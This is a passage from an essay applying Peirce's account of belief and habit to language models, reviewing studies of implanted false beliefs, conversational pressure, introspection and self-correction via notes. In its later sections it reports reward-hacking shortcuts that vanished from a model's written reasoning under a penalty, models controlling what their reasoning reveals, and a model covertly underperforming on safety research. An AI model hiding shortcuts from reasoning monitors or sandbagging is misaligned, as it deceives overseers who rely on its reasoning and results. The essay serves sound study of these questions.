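A probability of 15% has odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. The number β measures how sharply the model's choices follow its belief. Suppose β is 4 and the model's degree of belief is, at first, equally likely to be 7%, 15% or 40%. The model then accepts the 9-point bet and declines the 4-point bet.

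| Possible degree of belief | Chance of accepting the 9-point bet | Chance of declining the 4-point bet | Chance of doing both | How likely this degree of belief now is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 20% |
| 15% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 78% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |

The two bets suggest a belief of about 15%, which lets us predict answers we have not seen. If we ask the model for a number, it should say something near 14%, the average of the three possibilities weighted by the last column. If we tell it to screen only when the probability is at least 33.3%, it should say no with about 97% probability. If it instead says yes and reports 60%, that is evidence against the idea that a single belief lies behind its answers. With β at 1 instead of 4, a model that believed 15% would accept the first bet 61% of the time and the second 41% of the time, so its choices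 would tell us little about its belief.

The actual calculation allows any value between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to most of the cases and tested its predictions on a fifth that they had set aside. For the strongest models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the strongest models, they remained accurate for a field and a way of presenting the decision that had not been used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. When the strongest models were simply asked for a probability, their answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

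Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a rule, even though the two choices were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that capable models pass the first test, and some evidence that they pass the second. However, the decisions were only multiple-choice answers, and no patient was screened because of them. A spreadsheet that calculated a risk score and compared it with each threshold would also fit the formula perfectly. Those who think the right pattern of behaviour is enough for belief can reply that the spreadsheet's pattern is too narrow to count. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

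The hidden number also isn't a habit, because it concerns a single patient, whose profile the model has just read. The habit would be the model's general way of judging such patients, which lasts from one profile to the next.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied lasting tendencies by giving models new ones. They chose 24 false statements, some plausible and some absurd, and for each they described a world in which it was true. In one of these worlds, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the real figure is 350°F. In another, gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B, a model released by Meta, to accept each statement:

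- *Instruction.* They put a persuasive text in the model's context, choosing the best of 20.
- *Editing.* A program changed particular weights directly, to replace one association with another.
- *Training.* They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that fitted the false statement, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Editing worked badly throughout. Instruction and training both got the model to use most of the false facts without a reminder. When asked to write a program for a smart oven, it set the temperature for cakes to 450°F. The false temperature also affected its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs.

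The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the mistake in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against it for four rounds. The instructed model often abandoned the false fact, whereas the trained one mostly kept defending it, except on some of the most absurd statements, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Telling a model to *pretend* that the fact was true produced answers to direct questions that fit the fact, but the model stopped giving them when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

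Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different kinds there were. This hardly affected what the model said when asked directly about the fact, but it greatly affected whether the model used the fact in tasks and estimates. For Peirce, a habit covers every occasion of a certain kind, and the model seems to have needed a variety of occasions to acquire one.

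Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act as separate matters, and Slocum and colleagues looked at both. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads numbers inside the network and classifies a statement as true or false. After training on ordinary statements, the probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and most of the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes could distinguish most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Their success doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved those statements, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text does, and the probes might have detected that difference instead.

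The absurd statements did not always produce a single belief. The model that had learned the false law of gravity had two tendencies, and the form of the request determined which one appeared. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

The trained model's firmness is less impressive as a response to evidence, since its opponent in the debate was right. A pastry chef whose textbooks all said 450°F might argue just as hard, but she would change her mind when her cakes burned, whereas the model could not test the claim by baking. More worryingly, it made almost no difference to what the model came to accept whether the researchers rewrote its training documents to credit famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. Peirce would not have denied on these grounds that the model had a belief. In 1877 he described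 people who cling to an opinion by refusing to consider anything against it, and he counted this as a way of fixing belief, though a poor one. The model fits his later definition of belief as a self-controlled habit less well, because such a habit has to be open to correction.

### Talking a model out of arithmetic

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to get models to abandon claims they ought to maintain. They define a core belief as one on which many others depend, so that giving it up would force widespread changes to other beliefs. They chose five candidates: the Earth is round, astronauts landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. The first four differ in how much depends on them, and the researchers regarded the claim about Madrid as the least central of all five.

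Without offering evidence against any of these statements, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model cannot know anything because it only repeats its training data, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised how it argued. They held five fresh conversations for each model and statement. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment.

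Appeals to friendship were enough to make all eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, give up the claim that 2 + 2 = 4, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors available in February 2026 resisted these appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but the researchers found a way to persuade them all. These models first admitted that they could not check their own reasoning without relying on it, then accepted that they therefore could not reject the false claim. When they gave way, none took the obvious alternative of admitting that they could not answer the argument and continuing to believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

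The study establishes that such lapses happen, but not how often, because it counted one lapse in five conversations the same as five. Sokol and colleagues did not test people on the same conversations or measure whether models would have abandoned less important beliefs sooner. Their paper also describes the procedure inconsistently. According to the methods section, each conversation stopped at the first lapse, but according to the main figure's caption, every conversation ran for 20 turns. Only conversations that continued after the first lapse could show whether a model returned to its original answer.

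It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only their words, because Sokol and colleagues recorded what the models said and not what they would have done afterwards. One of the prompts required the model to state the falsehood plainly "as our shared ground". After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it. Peirce held that nobody can doubt something just by deciding to, because the old habit remains. One could test whether it remains in a model by getting the model to declare that 2 + 2 = 5 and then asking it to add up a restaurant bill. If it adds correctly, its habit of adding has survived the conversation, but if it starts to make mistakes, the pressure has changed more than its words.

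Neither this study nor the one on implanted facts measures whether a model changes its mind specifically for good reasons. The trained models resisted an opponent who was correct, while those under conversational pressure gave in without being shown any evidence. A better experiment would give the same model good evidence in some conversations and only pressure in others, then compare how much its answers and decisions changed. The 16-question method could supply the measurements.

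### Which thing has the belief?

If a language model agrees in one conversation that 2 + 2 = 5 while adding correctly in thousands of others, it is not obvious which entity, if any, has changed its mind. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what holds the beliefs.

| Candidate | What it is | How far its beliefs would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | the weights, which all its conversations share | every conversation |
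| The virtual instance | one model at work on one conversation, on whatever computers | until the conversation ends or another model takes over |
| The thread | a whole conversation, even if the company switches models halfway | until the conversation ends |
| The character | a stable set of views and values, such as those of a helpful assistant | wherever the model plays that character |

The implanted facts suggest that the habit belongs to the trained model, because the tendency to bake at 450°F lay in the weights and turned up in every new conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that answers depended partly on the model and partly on the individual conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model was continuing.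 Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the model also had a leaning on each case that carried across conversations.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to the thread, which he credits with "quasi-beliefs", and not to the abstract model. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he does so because the weights do not change during a conversation and because the same weights behave so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs fits them. The second reason is weaker for ordinary facts than for opinions or goals, since a model may play a pirate in one conversation and a lawyer in another but place Paris in France in both.

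Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because of how a model carries information forward. As it processes each piece of text, it stores intermediate results that later steps can use. In one experiment, a model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A pattern representing "rabbit" was active before the model began the line, and the line ended with that word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the pattern for "rabbit", so it might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". Moving the same model to another computer loses much less information, because the model can reprocess the conversation and rebuild nearly identical results.

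The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only a transcript lasts through the conversation. He compares the conversation to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, where passing on full notes would not turn the new doctor into the old one. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two copies of a model, unlike two doctors, would respond identically to the same notes. They add that the believer is the character, which the user and the model create together, as players do in Dungeons & Dragons. The character can therefore survive a change of model. This account fits a character that someone has invented with a chatbot over several weeks better than it fits the oven program, because the tendency to write 450°F was there before any user arrived.

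Characters also complicate the evidence from probes. Beckmann and Butlin report research in which the internal signal that separates true from false claims shifted with the character the model was playing, so a probe may reveal what that character accepts, while another character in the same network may accept something else. Characters also have some structure. *The Assistant Axis* had models play 275 roles and found that one main internal direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a character, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations, is as serious a candidate as the virtual instance.

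Asking a model whether it has stable habits would not help, because what it means by "I" can depend on what its trainers chose. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, a single instance, the whole family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences.

Peirce's definition makes it harder to choose between the trained model and the virtual instance as the holder of beliefs, because it requires the same holder to have a habit and be able to examine and change it. A person can turn a passing thought into a lasting habit through practice, but a conversation in which a model examines its own tendencies normally does not change its weights. The trained model is the best candidate for holding lasting habits, and the virtual instance for holding beliefs about the current patient or user, but neither clearly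 has both the habits and the ability to examine and change them.

### Words, pointing and logical form

The philosopher Catherine Legg raises a more basic doubt in her chapter in *Pragmatism Revisited* (2026), edited by Robert Lane. She starts from Peirce's division of signs into three kinds. A *symbol*, such as the word "smoke", stands for something by convention. An *index* has a real connection with a particular thing, as smoke from a chimney has with the fire below. An *icon* shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does.

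Legg argues that the engineers of language models have captured a form of symbol, but not Peirce's other two kinds of sign, indices and icons. On her account, a model without indices has no link to particular things that its statements could be checked against, and the lack of icons leaves what it says too weakly constrained by structure, especially logical structure. Drawing on Peirce, she also argues that grasping concepts and truth requires several thinkers who share an environment, keep acting in it and learn from the results.

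The first point is right about a model that receives only a question. It can explain how lifts work, but it can't find out whether a particular lift is working this morning. But by 2026, many systems built on language models can run programs and read instruments. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one of them why her website is slow. It runs a test on the server, gets a message that the disk is full, deletes some old files and runs the test again. The message is an index in Peirce's sense, because it came from that particular disk and would have been different if the disk had been half empty.

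Legg could answer that the test program is connected with the disk, while the model only receives more text. But an engineer in a control room also receives only readings, and we still say that her beliefs about the boiler are connected with it. A faulty gauge can fool her, but she checks suspicious readings in another way, which shows that she is answerable to the boiler and not just to the gauge. A system that did the same would be answerable to the disk. Legg's demand for continual learning is harder to meet, because what the model learns about the disk normally lasts only as long as the context.

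*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes a related objection, that models cannot have the intentions that would give their words a literal meaning. One reply is that a model may rely on its human sources, just as a man who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because he relies on others who can. The paper rejects this reply, perhaps rightly, but Peirce's definition of belief concerns readiness to act, and a system that sets an oven to 450°F is ready to do so whether or not its sentences have a literal meaning.

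Computer-checked proofs are a better test of the point about logic. These proofs are written in a formal language, and a program accepts one only if every step follows. Language models in 2026 can write long proofs that pass. If word association gave a model a 90% chance of getting each step right, fewer than one in a billion of its 200-step proofs would be free of errors. Even at 99% a step, only about 13% would be.

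A defender of Legg could reply that the checker provides the discipline. If it reports every mistake immediately and the model can try again, 90% accuracy per step is enough. Better evidence would therefore come from long proofs that the model writes without help and the checker sees only at the end. The experiment with the kidney patients had no checker, and the strongest models' decisions closely followed the thresholds that consistency requires. For example, anyone who accepts a bet that gains 4 points should also accept the same bet when it gains 9.

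These results count against the claim that models do not grasp logical form at all, but they don't rule out a narrower version of it. In early 2026, models that could add correctly still treated addition as negotiable, at least in what they said, when the conversation turned to friendship or the limits of knowledge, which a person who understands addition does not do.

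## Can language models examine and change their own habits?

A man who gives way too easily in arguments can notice this, resolve to stand firm, and practise until he does. To control a habit in the same way, a language model would need to be able to identify its tendencies, and what it wrote about them would need to affect what it did. It would also need to be able to make a lasting change because it judged one necessary.

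### Describing a habit that nobody mentioned

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues devised a way to test whether a model can describe its own tendencies. Researchers train a model on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then ask the model about that behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on models that anyone can download.

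The first model learned from examples to choose risky lotteries, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The researchers then asked whether it preferred risk or safety, and which it thought they had trained it to choose. All its answers fitted its training. A second model learned to write insecure code, and it acknowledged this in 85% of its answers. A third learned a game in which it had to get someone to say a particular word without saying it first. When the researchers asked which word it wanted, 66% of its answers pointed to the right one when the word was "ring", and 56% when it was "spring".

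The paper doesn't give figures for the same models before training, so we can't tell exactly how much the training added. It does explain how the effect may arise. Bozoukov and colleagues found that they could make a model without this training describe itself much as the trained one did by adding one fixed pattern to its activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates as it processes text.

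This suggests that a model may describe its habit accurately without having examined it. A pattern that pushes the model towards risk could make it both choose risky lotteries and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Similarly, embarrassment can make a man both blush and stammer, but his stammer is not a report of his blush. The word game fits this explanation less well, because the model had learned not to say the word. However, a push towards the general topic of rings could help with both the game and the questions.

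Researchers also disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider could not find out. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models that learned to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations. They were more accurate than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers altered the models' behaviour. Critics reply that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. For example, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

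Peirce's account doesn't require special access to one's own mind. In 1868 he denied that people have a power of introspection, and held that we learn about our own minds by inference from outward facts. A man whose wife tells him that he interrupts people can work on the habit as well as one who noticed it himself. The accuracy of the description matters more than its source. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that models describe their learned behaviour unreliably unless researchers train them to do it. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), these descriptions also get worse when the behaviour appears only after a particular trigger. A model that writes insecure code for only one customer may therefore describe its code as secure.

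Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examined how well models predict their own tendency to agree with statements. Training greatly improved the predictions but also shifted the tendency, so a model could learn a description that was no longer quite true. The paper therefore recommends measuring the behaviour again after training.

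### Noticing a planted thought

Other experiments test whether a model can report its internal states while it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted known states in models made by Anthropic so that he could check their reports against those states. He asked a model to talk about a word, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

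Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best strength and the best layer of the network. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought. The patterns also did not make the model more inclined to say yes when Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, which counts against the explanation that they simply biased it toward yes. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the pattern was affecting what the model wrote even while the model denied that it was there.

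Another experiment resembles the stage of self-control at which a person compares what he did with what he meant to do. Lindsey asked a model which word a sentence brought to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against earlier activations that represented what it was about to say, so altering those activations could mislead it.

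Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told models to write out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. In every model, the activations matched the aquarium pattern more closely when the model was told to think about aquariums, but they usually matched it somewhat even when it was told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction, whereas merely mentioning thoughts about aquariums had little or no effect. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded before the last layer, so the model could keep it out of the sentence it was writing.

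Lindsey points out that this control may not require introspection, since a model could use the same process to prepare to talk about a subject. The model is also not yet controlling a habit, because Lindsey chose what it should think about and nothing in the experiment changed how it would respond the next day.

Researchers have since found the detection effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen-32B could detect an injection even though it was applied only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detected something unusual but could not reliably identify it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the resulting criticism that models may only be detecting anomalies,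 since they cannot reliably distinguish interference with their activations from a strange input.

An anomaly alarm would still be useful for self-control. Someone who feels that an argument has gone wrong may recheck it before she knows where the mistake is. But the alarm can help correct a habit only if it leads to the right diagnosis, and models seem much weaker at diagnosis than at detection. Training can improve both. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and correct naming to 71.2%, for concepts not included in the training, with no false alarms.

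A model may fail to report a state that is affecting its behaviour unless it is trained to do so. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments with an injected pattern that the paper calls a pain state. The pattern changed what the model did, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often when questioned than it did in control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

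### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Describing a habit correctly may not change it. A man can truthfully say that he drinks too much and keep drinking. With a language model, we can examine whether the reasoning it writes before answering affects its answer.

Google accidentally provided evidence on this question. During training, models sometimes learn to pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts numbers might write one that prints the answers the test expects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any released model.

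Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the counts for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have changed as follows.

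| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the reasoning mentions | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, but someone who read only the reasoning and counted the suspicious words would have thought the habit was fading.

A model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts could still help it pass the checks, so training could reward it for keeping the habit but leaving it out of its reasoning. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty stopped such mentions in the penalized run.

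The run therefore shows that a model's conduct can differ from its stated deliberation, but not that it always does. Even at the end of training, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. The accident also put training pressure on the stated deliberation, which developers can avoid. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, because that could make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

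A model's reasoning is harder to separate from its conduct when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Arav Dhoot tested this on 11 models by adding hints to questions. The models often followed a simple hint without acknowledging it in their reasoning. When using the hint required a calculation, the rate of unacknowledged use was barely above the baseline. A person can multiply 6 by 7 silently while talking about something else, but has to write down the steps to multiply 6,482 by 7,319. If a model needs the written steps, changing them should change the answer.

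Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI announced one of its findings under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, while Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control. As far as anyone can tell, models sometimes leave things out of their reasoning even when they haven't been penalized for mentioning them. In a case that Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that its model did worse on safety research, mostly without any obvious decision to do so in its reasoning.

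None of this directly tests whether a statement about a habit can control the habit. Suppose a model writes, "I often forget about leap years, so I will check them," and then checks them. It might have checked anyway. Researchers could delete that sentence, let the model continue from the same point many times, and count the checks. The sentence worked as a resolution if the model checks much less often without it, and was only commentary otherwise.

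### A note for the next session

A resolution of this kind normally disappears with the conversation. Many systems that use language models for long tasks therefore let the model write notes in a file. At the start of the next session, a program puts the file back into the model's context.

Suppose a model repairs software for a small firm and often reports that a repair is finished without testing it. After a customer complains, the model reads through its earlier work, finds the same fault in several places, and writes in its file, "Run the tests before reporting that a repair is finished." From then on, it does so. It has compared its conduct with a standard and made a change that outlasts the conversation.

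The firm could measure the note's effect by giving the system the same 100 repairs under three conditions. Suppose it skips the tests 30 times with an empty file, 29 times with an equally long note about something else, and 4 times with its own note. The note would then account for nearly all of the improvement. A fourth condition, with the same advice written by an engineer, would show whether the note's authorship changed the result. It probably would not change it much, since the words in the context would be the same, though it would still affect whose judgment led to the change.

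Deleting one line of the file would end the habit, but by Peirce's reasoning this does not show that the habit is in the file and not in the model. Around 1902 he mocked a psychologist who cuts out part of a man's brain, finds that he can no longer speak, and concludes that the faculty of language was located there. Peirce replied that he could not have carried on his discussion if someone had stolen his inkstand, so his faculty of discussion was equally located in the inkstand. By the same reasoning, the habit belongs to the system made up of the weights, the file and the program that loads it, not to the weights alone or to the file alone, which cannot test anything.

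This answer works only if the parts reliably operate together. If the program loads the note every time and the model acts on it in many kinds of repair, the system has a real tendency that covers future cases. If the model reads the note but often fails to act on it, the note is like a resolution that a person has not yet impressed on himself.

Even a note that works may produce a weaker habit than training does. Models gave up false facts more easily when they had only read them in context than when they had been trained on them. A customer who says that testing wastes time might similarly persuade the model to drop its rule. The model also wrote the note only once, without practice, so the result is a habit only in Peirce's wider sense.

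How the model uses the note later matters more for self-control. Suppose a customer wants one spelling mistake corrected on a web page, and the full set of tests takes nine hours. A model that runs them anyway is following a rule it can no longer examine. One that changes the note to "Run the tests that the change could affect" has used the rule's purpose to improve it. If the model later finds that the new rule lets faults through, it should be able to change it again. A file of notes that grows but is never corrected would be much weaker evidence of self-control.

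### Control by developers and control by the model

The firm may also have told the model to review its work and record lessons. The resulting note is still not the firm's decision, just as a teacher who tells a pupil to learn from her mistakes doesn't decide which mistakes she will find. But if the instructions specify exactly which fault to look for and what to write, the model is only copying someone else's correction.

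Most lasting changes in language models come from developers, who observe a fault, decide what the model should do instead, and retrain it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts in 0.8% of cases, while models from several other companies did so in more than 10%. A model that rarely takes shortcuts has, in one sense, a good habit. But if developers produced that habit by training, they exercised the control, even if the model can now explain why cheating is wrong.

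| How a habit changes | Who finds the fault | Who decides on the change | Where the change is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | developers and their monitoring programs | developers | weights |
| The model writes training material, as in SEAL | a program that scores its answers | the model chooses the material; researchers decide when and how to train on it | weights |
| The model writes a note after reviewing its work | the model | the model, within its instructions | file |

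The kinds of control overlap, because developers can train the abilities a model needs to control itself. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect injected thoughts mainly because of the training that turns them into assistants, not the earlier training on text. An ability that developers trained can still be part of a model's self-control, since people also first learn self-control from others.

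Developers' training can also conflict with a model's attempts to correct itself. A company might retrain the repair model to finish jobs faster, and so strengthen the tendency to skip tests that the note was meant to correct. The tendency in the system's weights would then conflict with the older rule in its file. If the system noticed that it was skipping tests again and rewrote the rule so that it worked, it would exercise some control over a habit that its developers had given it. However, it could not undo the retraining, and anyone at the company could delete the file.
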